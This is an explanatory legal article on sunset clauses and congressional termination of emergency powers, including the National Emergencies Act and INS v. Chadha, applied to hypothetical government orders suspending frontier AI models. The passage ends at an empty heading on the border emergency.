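# Sunset and congressional termination clauses for emergency powers over AI

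## What is an emergency power, and in what ways can a legislature end one?

An emergency power is an authority that the executive branch of a government may use only after declaring or finding an emergency. Examples include powers to freeze bank accounts, take over communications networks or control domestic transport. Many national constitutions grant such powers directly, and a declaration of emergency under them can let the head of state suspend some or all constitutional rights. In the United States, by contrast, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) explains that the Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, that most of these powers come from statutes passed by Congress, and that those statutes do not override constitutional rights. Because Congress grants most of the powers, it can also limit them. It may add a sunset clause, which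 ends a law, a declaration or an order on a set date unless someone renews it, or it may reserve the right to end an emergency by vote.

Emergency powers became an issue for AI in June 2026, when a US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from two models that Anthropic had already released, and the company disabled both for every customer to comply, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The following month, House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, which would authorise federal officials to order such shutdowns, and both bills were still pending in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

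### Why legislatures grant powers in advance

Legislatures grant emergency powers in advance because they expect to be too slow once an emergency begins. An emergency is sudden, so existing laws may not cover it, and a two-chamber legislature that has to deliberate cannot always pass a new law in time. According to Goitein, the president is meant to hold the extra authority only until the emergency passes or Congress has had time to act.

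*National Emergency Powers* (2021), a report by Congress's research agency, the Congressional Research Service, traces the practice to 1792, when resistance to a federal whiskey tax was growing. Congress authorised the president to call out the militia, but required him first to issue a proclamation warning the insurgents to stop. George Washington issued one in August 1794, and when the insurgency continued, he took command of the troops.

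A legislature that delegates emergency powers in advance at least sets the conditions before the executive acts. In the spring of 1861, by contrast, Abraham Lincoln blockaded the southern ports and enlarged the army by 22,714 men on his own authority while Congress was out of session, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies. He told Congress in July that he had trusted it to ratify these measures "whether strictly legal or not", and it approved the enlargement of the forces.

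But a legislature that grants a power in advance does not know who will use it or for what, and the grants accumulate. In 1973 a Senate committee identified about 470 provisions of federal law that gave the executive extraordinary authority in a national emergency. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, now counts 137 powers that a president's emergency declaration may make available, and another 13 that become available when Congress declares the emergency.

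### How a declaration unlocks powers in other statutes

Most of these provisions can't be used until the president formally declares an emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA, 50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651) governs the procedure but creates no emergency powers. The president proclaims a national emergency, immediately sends the proclamation to Congress, and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The NEA does not define an emergency, and the declaration takes effect without anyone's approval. Before using a power, the president must also name the provisions of law under which he proposes to act, either in the declaration or in an executive order.

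In February 2019, for example, President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border and invoked a section of military law that releases military construction money during a declared emergency. He wanted the money for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Sanctions and other economic measures mostly rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which covers threats that arise wholly or in substantial part outside the United States.

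Some emergency powers need no declaration. The Insurrection Act, for example, lets the president deploy federal troops at home to put down unrest. Other laws require only an official's finding that a specified danger exists.

### The statute, the declaration and the order

A hypothetical case helps show what can expire. Suppose Congress passes a Model Suspension Act, which allows the president to order a developer to suspend a frontier model during a national emergency. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and bills define them by training compute, cost or revenue. On 1 March 2028 the president declares a national emergency over AI-assisted attacks on hospital networks and names the Act as the law he will use. On 3 March he issues an emergency order, a particular command under that power, requiring a company called Northgate to take its model, Heron, offline for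 90 days.

Heron is now offline because of a statute, a declaration and an order, and each of them can end separately.

If the Model Suspension Act has a sunset clause and Congress does not renew it before the expiration date, the president loses the power itself, and no new declaration can restore it. The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970, which let the president impose certain wage and price controls for about three years, expired this way in 1974. What would happen to Heron depends on whether the Act allows orders already issued to outlive it, which a careful drafter would specify in the text.

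If the declaration ends but the Act remains in force, the power becomes dormant again, and a president can reactivate it with another declaration. The NEA provides that when a joint resolution or presidential proclamation terminates an emergency, powers used because of it "shall cease to be exercised", with exceptions for actions already taken, pending proceedings and penalties already incurred. So if Northgate had secretly kept Heron running in April, the government could still pursue the fine after the emergency ended. The wording is less clear on whether the suspension would end too. Continuing to enforce it looks like exercising a power, which must stop, but the order of 3 March also looks like an action already taken, which termination does not affect.

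The order can also run out alone. On 1 June 2028 the 90 days are over and Northgate may switch Heron back on, while the Act and the declaration remain in force. Nothing so far would stop the president from signing a second order that afternoon. A statute can make this harder by requiring new evidence. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act as introduced has such a rule: a final order suspending a model would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary of Commerce could renew it only on a fresh finding. (The bill was under revision at the end of November 2026, with no new text released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).)

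### Four exits and their defaults

The president can always withdraw the order or proclaim the emergency over. If he does not want to, Heron can come back online in four other ways. These differ most in what happens if no one acts.

| Exit | Who must act to end the suspension | Who must act to keep it going | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to terminate | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over his veto | Nobody | Heron stays offline |
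| Fixed expiry date | Nobody | Whoever has the right to renew | Heron returns on the date |
| Lapse unless the legislature approves | Nobody | Both chambers, by a vote to continue | Heron returns when the approval period ends |
| Court ruling | Someone with the right to sue, then a judge | Nobody | Heron stays offline |

#### A vote to terminate

Congress can vote by several kinds of resolution, which differ in whether the president has a say. A one-house resolution, also called a simple resolution, passes a single chamber. A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but does not go to the president. A joint resolution passes both chambers and then goes to the president, who may sign or veto it like a bill. The Constitution requires this submission to the president, called presentment, for any measure with the force of law.

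If a one-house or concurrent resolution were enough to bring Heron back, an ordinary majority could do it and the president could not block it. Such a resolution is a legislative veto, a vote of one or both chambers that cancels executive action without going to the president for signature. The NEA originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution. After the Supreme Court ruled against the legislative veto in 1983, Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution in 1985 (Congressional Research Service, *National Emergencies Act*, 2025).

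A joint resolution to end a declared national emergency, or termination resolution, therefore needs the signature of the president, who will often have declared the emergency. If the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if every seat is filled and every member votes. In that case, 34 senators can keep the emergency going against the other 66 and the entire House. Congress could instead repeal the Model Suspension Act, or pass a law that cancels only the order on Heron, but the president could veto either measure too.

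Often the vote never takes place, because nobody introduces a resolution or a committee declines to move it. Legislatures try to prevent this with an expedited procedure, which limits debate and requires a committee and a chamber to act by fixed deadlines. The NEA gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a termination resolution and the chamber three more to vote on it. However, either chamber can vote to depart from those deadlines, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the NEA has no explicit mechanism for enforcing them. Even when an expedited procedure brings a resolution to a vote, it doesn't make it easier to win the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

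#### A fixed expiry date

Under an expiry date, whoever wants to keep Heron offline must get the power renewed, and how hard that is depends on who may renew it. Extending the wage and price controls past their expiry would have taken an act of Congress, but the president can extend a national emergency himself. Under the NEA, every declared emergency ends on its anniversary unless, within the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice in the Federal Register that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. In the invented case, he could do so from 1 December 2028, and one notice would extend the emergency to March 2030. An expiry date that the president can extend ends emergencies he has forgotten or no longer wants, but offers little protection against a president who wants to continue one.

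#### Lapse unless the legislature approves

Under an approval requirement, the emergency or the order lapses unless the legislature votes to continue it, so the president can no longer renew it alone. This is similar to an ordinary sunset clause, since Congress can extend any expiring law by passing another. In practice, though, an approval requirement usually sets a short period, and legislators vote on the particular emergency.

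Federal law already lets the president take control of the Washington, D.C., police department for 30 days, after which his control ends unless Congress extends it. As that deadline approached in 2025, President Trump said he would declare a national emergency to keep control if Congress did not act. Goitein objects that none of the 137 powers available under such a declaration gives the president any authority over the department. She seems right about the law, but the episode shows that a president who loses one power may try to use another.

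If Congress approves the suspension by joint resolution, the resolution still goes to the president, but he wants it to become law and has no reason to veto it. Since both chambers must approve, a majority in either one can bring Heron back by rejecting the suspension or by not voting on it. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, recommends a 30-day rule of this type for all national emergencies that a president declares. The danger is that an order can lapse while it is still needed. If Congress were deadlocked while the attacks on hospitals continued, the power to keep Heron offline would end.

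#### A court ruling

Legislators take no part in a court's ruling on an emergency order. Northgate, or someone else the order injures, has to sue, and a judge has to conclude that the order violates a statute or the Constitution. Congress can influence the ruling beforehand by writing precise conditions into the Act, which give the judge a standard for reviewing the order.

President Biden's 2022 attempt to cancel student debt is a recent example. After Congress had failed to legislate on the problem, he relied on an emergency power over student loans. The Supreme Court blocked the plan, holding that the power covered smaller changes to repayment terms but not outright forgiveness. That ruling ended one use of the power and left the underlying statute in place. Northgate could likewise win if the president had suspended Heron on grounds that the Model Suspension Act does not recognise. Its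 case would be much weaker if it argued only that the attacks had stopped and the order was no longer needed, unless the Act made a continuing danger a condition of the order and let a court check it.

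## How did Congress reserve the power to end emergencies, and why did the Supreme Court strike it down?

In the National Emergencies Act of 1976, Congress reserved the right to end any national emergency by concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto. Legislative vetoes like this were by then more than forty years old and had started with a dispute about reorganising government departments.

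### From reorganisation plans to wartime powers

In 1929 President Herbert Hoover asked Congress to let him reorganise the executive branch on his own authority, and offered Congress a say over his plans in return. A 1932 law allowed either chamber to disapprove a plan by simple resolution. Scholars generally treat that law as the first legislative veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026). However, an 1867 statute had already required a joint committee of Congress to approve the White House's repair and furnishing accounts before the government made further payments on them. Hoover soon doubted his concession, and shortly before leaving office in 1933 he cited an opinion by his attorney general, William Mitchell, which questioned whether one chamber could disapprove administrative acts without passing legislation.

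Congress kept returning to the arrangement anyway. It renewed the reorganisation power without a veto in 1933, with a two-chamber veto in 1939 and with a one-chamber veto in 1949. Justice Byron White set out this history in his dissent in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). He counted 115 reorganisation plans that presidents had submitted, 23 of which Congress had disapproved.

The constitutional question is older than the legislative veto. In 1854 Attorney General Caleb Cushing concluded that a chamber of Congress could not give orders to the head of a department by resolution, because such a resolution had not passed both chambers and gone to the president. He allowed an exception if a properly enacted law had already made the official subject to such resolutions, since the president who approved that law had consented to them. Defenders of the legislative veto relied on much the same reasoning more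 than a century later.

During the Second World War, Congress began attaching the veto to emergency powers. The Lend-Lease Act and the First War Powers Act of 1941, and the price control and wage stabilisation statutes of 1942, all provided that the president's powers would end if Congress adopted a concurrent resolution. White wrote that more than 30 wartime statutes contained some form of legislative veto, and that Franklin Roosevelt accepted it in exchange for exceptional authority. Roosevelt signed the Lend-Lease Act without objecting publicly, but privately he thought its termination provision was unconstitutional.

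Congress used the legislative veto far more often in the 1970s. By one count, it put 295 veto procedures in 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975, more than half of them in 1970 or later.

### The emergencies of 1933 to 1971

A veto in one wartime statute did not let Congress end a general declaration of national emergency, which could activate powers across many other laws. In 1973 a Senate special committee under Frank Church and Charles Mathias reported that the United States had been in a state of declared emergency since March 1933, when Roosevelt closed the banks. Three later proclamations were also still in force. Harry Truman had issued one in 1950 during the Korean War, and Richard Nixon had issued two, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. The reasons for most of these had long passed, but no one had ended the declarations, so a president could still use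 the roughly 470 emergency provisions the committee identified.

Section 101 of the NEA ended the powers that officials held under existing declarations, effective two years after the Act became law on 14 September 1976. For future emergencies, section 202 let Congress end them by concurrent resolution. In *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Dayton (2023) says Congress intended that the president could act at once, Congress would review each emergency every six months, and any member could use expedited procedures to bring a termination resolution to the floor.

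Congress could use the same vote to cut off powers under IEEPA, which it passed the following year. A president needs a declaration under the NEA to use IEEPA's economic powers, so ending the emergency would generally end the authority for sanctions too. The one exception was that the president could keep certain foreign property frozen after the emergency ended if he judged this necessary because of claims against the country concerned. Congress could block this as well by saying so in its concurrent resolution.

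Congress had already written a similar provision for military action. Section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution of 1973 applies when US forces are fighting abroad without a declaration of war or specific statutory authorisation, and it requires the president to remove them if Congress so directs by concurrent resolution. *Statutory Legislative Procedures*, a part of the House of Representatives' rules manual, reproduces the timetable, which gives each chamber in turn the same 15 days in committee and three on the floor as the NEA. If neither chamber votes to depart from these deadlines, the whole process takes about five weeks, plus some days for negotiation if the two chambers pass different texts. (The 60-day limit on unauthorised deployments is a separate provision of the same law.)

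### Six names on a House resolution

The Supreme Court struck down this system in a deportation case unrelated to war or emergencies. Jagdish Rai Chadha was born in Kenya, held a British passport and came to the United States in 1966 on a student visa. The visa expired in 1972, and the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) began proceedings to deport him the next year.

Immigration law allowed the attorney general to suspend a person's deportation if they had lived in the country for at least seven years, were of good moral character, and deportation would cause extreme hardship to them or their close family. An immigration judge found that Chadha qualified and suspended his deportation on 25 June 1974. The attorney general then had to report the suspension to Congress, and either chamber had until the end of its next session to pass a resolution against it. If neither did, the attorney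 general had to cancel the deportation.

For almost a year and a half, neither chamber acted. On 12 December 1975, a week before the time ran out, Representative Eilberg, chairman of the House immigration subcommittee, introduced a resolution opposing permanent residence for six people, including Chadha. He told the House that his committee had reviewed 340 cases and felt that these six did not meet the statutory requirements, particularly on hardship. The House passed the resolution on 16 December without debate or a recorded vote, and members had no printed copy. The Senate did not vote on the resolution, and it was never sent to the president.

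House members may not have understood what they were doing. When Eilberg brought a similar resolution a year earlier, a colleague asked whether it merely confirmed what the attorney general intended to do. Eilberg said that it did as far as the finding of deportability was concerned. The Court later called this answer an obfuscation, because the purpose of such a resolution was to overrule the attorney general.

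After the vote, the immigration judge reopened the case and, in November 1976, ordered Chadha deported. The INS agreed with Chadha that the veto was unconstitutional but believed it could not disregard the House on that ground. This left nobody in the case to defend the statute, so the House and the Senate joined it. An appeals court ruled for Chadha in 1980. The Supreme Court heard argument twice and decided in his favour on 23 June 1983.

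### The majority's test for legislative action

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six of the nine justices, began with the Constitution's single procedure for making law. Both chambers must pass a measure (bicameralism), and Congress must then present it to the president (presentment). At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, James Madison warned that Congress might avoid the president's veto by calling a law a "resolution" or "vote", so the delegates added a clause that extends presentment to every order, resolution or vote that needs the agreement of both chambers.

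But some of what a chamber does is not lawmaking, such as settling certain internal matters alone. To decide whether the House had legislated when it voted against Chadha, Burger asked whether the vote had the purpose and effect of "altering the legal rights, duties, and relations of persons" outside the legislative branch. It clearly did, because the attorney general would have cancelled the deportation without the vote and had to carry it out afterward.

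Burger gave two further arguments for this. First, without the veto in the immigration statute, Congress could have forced Chadha's deportation only by passing a law, if it could have done so at all. Second, the Constitution lists the occasions when one chamber may act alone with binding effect. The House can impeach, and the Senate can try impeachments, confirm appointments and approve treaties. Since the framers had spelled out these exceptions, Burger would not infer another. He concluded that Congress must abide by a delegation of power until it changes or revokes that delegation by law.

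He accepted that the legislative veto might be useful, but held that convenience could not save it.

The opinion left Congress other forms of control. In a footnote, Burger wrote that Congress clearly has the power to set time limits on delegated authority and to require reports. He also approved of laws that delay an executive measure until Congress has had time to legislate against it. In another footnote, he noted that when the Convention discussed how hard it would be to repeal laws, Madison expected legislators to limit the duration of doubtful laws so that they would need renewal instead of repeal. A sunset clause on an emergency power closely fits this description. The power expires on the set date without Congress passing anything, so the president has nothing to veto.

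Chadha's case involved a vote by one chamber, whereas the NEA required both. Two weeks later, the Court removed most of the doubt about whether its reasoning covered two-chamber vetoes when it affirmed, without an opinion, a ruling against one over Federal Trade Commission rules. The result followed from Burger's reasoning, because a concurrent resolution passes both chambers but never goes to the president.

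### What Powell would have left standing

Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win but thought the majority's ruling was too broad. In his view, the House had acted like a court by deciding that six named people did not meet criteria in a statute, without giving them a hearing or a lawyer. He would have decided the case on that ground and left open whether every legislative veto violated the presentment requirement. He noted that the answer might depend on context and that very different laws contained vetoes, including the War Powers Resolution.

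Burger replied that the comparison with a court was imperfect, because the House had not taken a case away from judges. Chadha was the only party to the decision to let him stay, and he had won, so nobody could have appealed it.

If the Court had adopted Powell's approach, the NEA's concurrent resolution might well have survived. A vote to end a national emergency is a general decision about public policy and doesn't judge whether a named person meets a legal standard. A vote to cancel one emergency order would be harder to classify. In the invented case of the Heron model, a resolution lifting the suspension would single out one company, Northgate, as the House had singled out Chadha. But it would relieve the company of a burden instead of imposing one.

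### White's account of what Congress would lose

White dissented, mainly on practical grounds. He counted nearly 200 statutes whose veto provisions the ruling would invalidate, including the NEA, which he credited with settling a long-standing problem of unchecked emergency power. He argued that without the veto, Congress would have to either refuse to delegate powers the government needed or delegate them with no reliable way to control their use.

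He considered the alternatives and found each weaker. Hearings and investigations inform Congress but give it no authority over the outcome. A waiting period gives Congress time, but it must still pass a new law to stop the executive. A law passed after the event may come too late to repair the damage, as when Congress cancels an arms sale already promised to a foreign government.

White could show that Congress had used its vetoes. Besides the 23 reorganisation plans, one chamber or the other had disapproved 65 presidential attempts to delay spending, and the executive had not protested. There is no comparable record for national emergencies. Dayton notes that Congress held no vote on a resolution to terminate one before 2019, so the original NEA veto was never used. It is unclear from the absence of votes whether the possibility of one made presidents more careful, or whether Congress would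 have left most emergencies alone even if *Chadha* had gone the other way.

### Is a condition in a statute a new law?

Cushing's exception of 1854 reappeared in the litigation as an argument that Congress could attach conditions to a power it granted. Congress did not have to let the attorney general suspend deportations, and when it did, it provided that a suspension would become permanent only if neither chamber objected. Both chambers had passed that condition and a president had signed it, so the House's objection in 1975 arguably made no new law and only triggered a result that existing law already provided for. In 1977 a lower court had used similar reasoning in *Atkins v. United States* to uphold a one-chamber veto over the president's recommendations on federal salaries.

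The invented Model Suspension Act could provide that Heron's suspension ends on 1 June, when the attacks on hospitals stop, or when both chambers vote to end it. The arrival of 1 June would not be an act of legislation. On this argument, the vote would not be one either, because all three conditions are in the same statute.

Burger answered in part that a president's signature cannot make an unconstitutional procedure valid. If Article I requires presentment, Congress and the president cannot waive it by ordinary statute. He added that eleven presidents, from Woodrow Wilson to Ronald Reagan, had objected to legislative vetoes, and that presidents often sign laws containing parts they believe to be invalid. This refutes the idea that presidents had consented. But Burger assumed that the later vote is legislation, and under the argument about conditions it is not.

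His more substantial answer was that the vote involves a new policy decision. The legislators who passed the Act settled the matter when they chose 1 June, so no one has to decide anything when that date comes. In a vote to end the suspension, members of Congress make a later choice, for whatever reasons they like. If a statute could authorise such votes without presentment, Congress could delegate very broad powers once and then direct their use through resolutions the president could not veto.

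White had a good reply to this. Executive agencies also make policy under delegated authority, and their regulations bind the public although neither chamber votes on them and no president signs them. If the original statute is considered sufficient for those regulations, it should also be sufficient for a check that Congress kept for itself. In 1939 the Court had even upheld farm laws that gave private people a decisive vote. One required the affected farmers to approve marketing restrictions, and another let producers block marketing orders from the Secretary of Agriculture. Farmers voting on such measures are as free as members of Congress to vote however they like.

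Burger argued that agencies are different because they must stay within the limits of a statute and courts can enforce those limits. But White pointed out that the majority knew of no case in which a court had reviewed a decision to suspend a deportation.

White seems right that the majority's test, read literally, covers too much, since agency regulations routinely alter people's rights and duties. The ruling is easier to defend as a limit on Congress than as a limit on the conditions that can end a power. A statute may let a date, an event, an official or a group of farmers determine when a power ends, but it may not give that role to Congress, because the Constitution prescribes how Congress must act when it changes the legal position of people outside it. The Court said nearly the same thing three years later in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), a case about budget cuts, when it held that once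 Congress has enacted a law, it can control how the law is carried out only indirectly, by passing another one.

White also argued that the veto preserved the substance of the constitutional procedure. Chadha could become a permanent resident only if the attorney general favoured it and neither chamber objected, so in effect the executive, the House and the Senate all had to agree, as they would for a bill. Burger refused to treat a chamber's silence as a vote in favour.

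Even if he had accepted the comparison, it would have done little to support the NEA. A declaration of emergency took effect immediately, and both chambers had to vote to end it against the president's wishes. An emergency could therefore continue with the support of the president and only one chamber, which is less agreement than a bill needs.

The NEA's veto was more attractive than the one in Chadha's case in another way. The House's vote required a man's deportation, while a vote to end an emergency mainly takes powers away from officials and restores the law that applied before. Under the majority's test, this difference doesn't matter. Ending the suspension of Heron would change Northgate's rights and the duties of the officials enforcing the order, which is enough to make it legislative. Pennsylvania's highest court later reached a similar conclusion about a governor's emergency under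 the state's constitution.

### Why the delegated power survived

Once the Court had decided that the veto was invalid, it had to decide whether the attorney general still had the power to suspend deportations. This depended on severability, which is whether the rest of a statute remains in force when one part is unconstitutional. The House and Senate argued that if the veto was invalid, the power was too. If the Court had agreed, Chadha would have been deported despite winning his constitutional argument, because the attorney general would never have had the authority to let him stay.

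Courts were to remove only the invalid part of a statute unless it was evident that the legislature would not have enacted the rest without it. Burger relied first on a clause in the immigration statute providing that if any provision were held invalid, the remainder would not be affected. He then found that the rest could work by itself, because the attorney general would go on suspending deportations and reporting them to Congress, which could still respond by passing a law.

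Before 1940, a deportable person could stay lawfully only if Congress passed a private bill, a law for one individual's benefit. This was so slow that the House once spent five and a half hours on four such bills and finished none of them. In 1940 Congress let the attorney general suspend deportations unless both chambers disapproved, and in 1948 it required both chambers to approve each case. Within a year, a House committee reported that this was unworkable for the thousands of cases the attorney general submitted annually. Congress adopted the one-chamber veto in 1952.

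Burger took this to mean that Congress wanted to be rid of individual cases, and he saw too little evidence that it would have gone back to private bills had it known the veto was invalid. White and Justice William Rehnquist, the other dissenter, thought Congress would not have granted the power without the veto, because for some forty years it had changed the form of its control over suspensions but had never given it up. The dissenters probably had the stronger argument about what Congress had wanted. Burger's position was stronger on the text, because Congress had written a clause telling courts to preserve the rest of the statute.

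The Court again severed a veto from the rest of a law, the Airline Deregulation Act, in *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987). According to the Congressional Research Service, the decision did not make every veto severable, but lower courts have generally reached the same result since. A federal appeals court reached the opposite result in *City of New Haven v. United States*, also in 1987, holding that the president's power to delay spending under a 1974 budget law could not stand without the veto that Congress had attached to it. Congress amended the law that year to remove the veto.

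As a result, presidents usually kept the powers that Congress had granted in exchange for a veto, and Congress lost the veto. This was especially likely for national emergencies because the emergency powers are in other statutes. Even if a court had refused to sever the concurrent resolution provision and had struck down the entire NEA, those powers would probably have survived. The ruling would have strengthened the president's position by removing the requirements to publish and renew declarations.

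Congress can write an inseverability clause, which ends a delegated power if a court strikes down Congress's veto over it. It used something similar in 1986, when it transferred Washington's two federal airports to a new authority and gave a board made up of members of Congress a veto over the authority's main decisions. If a court order stopped the board from acting, the authority could not take any action that it was required to submit to the board. The Supreme Court struck down the board's role in 1991, and Congress had to revise the scheme. If the Model Suspension Act contained a concurrent-resolution veto without such a clause, a court would probably void the veto and let the president keep the power to suspend models.

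### The 1985 amendment

For two years after *Chadha*, the NEA still contained a termination procedure that courts would not have enforced. Congress replaced it with a joint resolution in August 1985, as part of a law authorising foreign affairs programmes. The change brought the NEA into line with the Court's reading of the Constitution, but it also let presidents veto attempts to end their own emergencies.

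Congress could have responded to *Chadha* with reforms that had already been suggested. In 1984 Joe Biden, then a senator, argued in a law review article that the decision had revived the case for sunset clauses. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, had proposed a fast procedure for laws that would confirm executive actions. Dayton treats these two ideas, automatic expiration and a quick vote on extensions, as the core of the reform that the NEA needs. The 1985 amendment adopted neither, so an emergency would still continue unless Congress acted to stop it, which had become much harder.

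Congress did not make the same change to the War Powers Resolution, although Dayton told the subcommittee that it had. In the text printed in *Statutory Legislative Procedures*, from the House manual for the Congress that began in January 2025, section 5(c) still refers to a concurrent resolution, with a note that members should read it in light of *Chadha*. Congress instead added a separate expedited procedure in the Senate for bills and joint resolutions that would require the removal of forces. Members have also continued to use section 5(c), and House committees reported concurrent resolutions under it on Somalia in 1993, Bosnia in 1998 and Yugoslavia in 1999. Such a resolution can show a president that majorities in Congress oppose a deployment, but after *Chadha* it is very doubtful that he would be legally obliged to obey it.

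### Vetoes that continue by agreement

Congress kept writing legislative vetoes after the *Chadha* decision. One survey found nearly 1,000 new ones between the decision and the end of 2013, although the Congressional Research Service cautions that the total seems to count spending provisions again each year Congress re-enacts them. Some require the approval of a congressional committee, which departs even further from the constitutional procedure than a vote of one chamber does. For example, under the appropriations act for 2026, certain charges that support a working capital fund need the approval of the House and Senate appropriations committees.

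Courts would probably not enforce these provisions, but agencies often comply with them. The Defense Department's own regulations require approval from Congress before the department moves certain funds between purposes. The department does not consider itself legally bound by this requirement, but it has good reason to respect it. It returns to Congress every year for money and for changes to defence law, and legislators who felt ignored could make both harder to get.

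Scholars disagree about how much power Congress lost in 1983. Some say *Chadha* contributed to the growth in presidential power. Others, including the law professor Curtis Bradley, reply that Congress has developed many formal and informal substitutes. The spending examples support Bradley, but they depend on an agency needing something from Congress each year. An order that freezes a bank account or suspends an AI model costs the government little to keep in force. A president maintaining one would need much less from the appropriations committees, so an informal understanding with them would be a weak replacement for the vote Congress had before 1983.

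## How often has Congress ended an emergency since 1983?

Congress has used a resolution to end one national emergency since 1983. President Biden signed the joint resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. The Congressional Research Service found that members had introduced 16 resolutions to terminate emergencies by February 2025, and that the House or the Senate had taken some action on 13 of them. The first appears to date from October 2005, twenty years after Congress made joint resolutions the way to end an emergency.

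### The expedited procedure

Most measures in Congress fail without a vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide what reaches the floor, and in the Senate a minority can keep debate going unless three-fifths of senators vote to stop it. Congress copied the NEA's expedited procedure from the War Powers Resolution, whose drafters wanted to prevent both kinds of obstruction.

Any member can introduce a termination resolution at any time. The committee's 15 days start the day after referral, and if both chambers use all their time in committee and on the floor, the process takes 36 days. If they pass different texts, a joint committee has six days to agree on one, and both chambers must vote on the result within six more days.

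In the Senate, a committee that misses its deadline automatically loses control of the resolution, which has happened twice. In the House, a member must move to take the resolution away from the committee, and a majority can defeat that motion by tabling it. The procedure therefore helps a minority much more in the Senate, where a few determined members can usually get a vote and a simple majority can then pass the resolution.

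The deadlines apply when the chambers negotiate in a joint committee but not when they send amendments back and forth, so one chamber could stall a resolution by ignoring the other's changes. They also don't apply to a vote to override a veto, which follows each chamber's ordinary rules.

Neither chamber has ever taken a termination resolution through the NEA's procedure from start to finish. Instead, the House usually writes a special rule for the resolution, and the Senate schedules it by unanimous consent. Because the Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, a chamber can also suspend the NEA's procedure.

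### The six-month review

The NEA requires each chamber to meet within six months of a declaration, and in every six-month period after that, to "consider a vote" on whether the emergency should end. During the 1975 debate, Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House that members were forcing themselves to confront emergencies at regular intervals.

Congress has hardly ever met to consider ending an emergency. In 1980 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee twice reviewed President Carter's Iran emergency, and each time wrote to him that termination was not warranted. Its chairman, Frank Church, had led the inquiry behind the National Emergencies Act. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such meeting on any emergency until 2005. The Iran emergency is still in force, and by November 2026 it had lasted 94 six-month periods.

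Congress has a duty to review every emergency twice a year, but in practice both chambers treat the review as an opportunity to vote if someone introduces a resolution. The Senate even seems to allow only one expedited vote on an emergency in each six-month period. When a COVID-19 resolution arrived from the House in February 2023, the Senate had already voted on that emergency in the current period, and the committee's 15 days apparently did not start until the next period began on 13 March.

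### How many members can save an emergency

At full attendance, either 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain a veto and keep an emergency going. Those 34 senators are about 6 per cent of Congress.

A resolution that passes by the narrowest majority at full attendance, with 51 senators and 218 representatives, needs another 16 senators and 72 representatives for Congress to override a veto. Only members who vote count towards the two-thirds, so absences lower both the number needed to override and the number needed to prevent it. If 89 senators vote, for example, 60 can override and 30 can prevent it.

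### The record

The table covers the 13 resolutions that Congress acted on up to February 2025 and three later ones on the Canada emergency. Joint resolutions carry the prefix H.J.Res. if they began in the House and S.J.Res. if they began in the Senate. The numbering restarts with each two-year Congress, so H.J.Res. 46 appears twice.

| Resolution | Emergency | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
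| H.J.Res. 69 (2005) | Hurricane Katrina | No recorded vote | President Bush revoked the proclamation first |
| H.J.Res. 46 (2019) | Southern border | House 245–182, Senate 59–41; House override attempt 248–181 | Veto stood |
| S.J.Res. 54 (2019) | Southern border | Senate 54–41, House 236–174; Senate override attempt 53–36 | Veto stood |
| H.J.Res. 46 and 52 (2021) | COVID-19 | None on the resolutions | House switched off the expedited procedure |
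| S.J.Res. 38 (2022) | COVID-19 | Senate 48–47 | No House action |
| S.J.Res. 63 (2022) | COVID-19 | Senate 62–36 | No House action |
| H.J.Res. 7 (2023) | COVID-19 | House 229–197, Senate 68–23 | President Biden signed it |
| H.J.Res. 68, 70, 71, 74 and 79 (2023) | Sanctions relating to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria | House rejected each, with 26 to 30 in favour and 381 to 394 against | Emergencies continued |
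| Senate resolution (April 2025) | Drug trafficking from Canada | Senate 51–48 | No House vote |
| Senate resolution (October 2025) | Drug trafficking from Canada | Senate passed it, short of two-thirds | No House vote |
| H.J.Res. 72 (2025–26) | Drug trafficking from Canada | House 219–211 | In a Senate committee in April 2026 |

In October 2025 the Senate also passed resolutions to end the emergencies behind the tariffs on Brazil and on most other countries, bringing the number of such resolutions introduced to at least 21. None of these later resolutions passed both chambers.

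The five votes of July 2023 were the first on emergencies that invoke IEEPA, and the House rejected every resolution by more than 350 votes. Most members evidently wanted the sanctions to continue, so those emergencies would have continued even if the president had no veto.

The veto clearly kept the border emergency in force. Under the original NEA, which let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, the votes of February and March 2019 would have terminated it. The only other emergency in the table that Congress's votes would have ended under that rule is COVID-19, which ended anyway. However, some members may have voted to end the border emergency because they expected a veto, and others may never have introduced resolutions for the same reason.

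A resolution may also have an effect without passing. In 2005 Representative George Miller introduced one against the proclamation President Bush issued after Hurricane Katrina. Bush revoked the proclamation 14 days later, one day before the committee's deadline to act on the resolution. The timing suggests that the prospect of a vote may have influenced him.

### The border emergency

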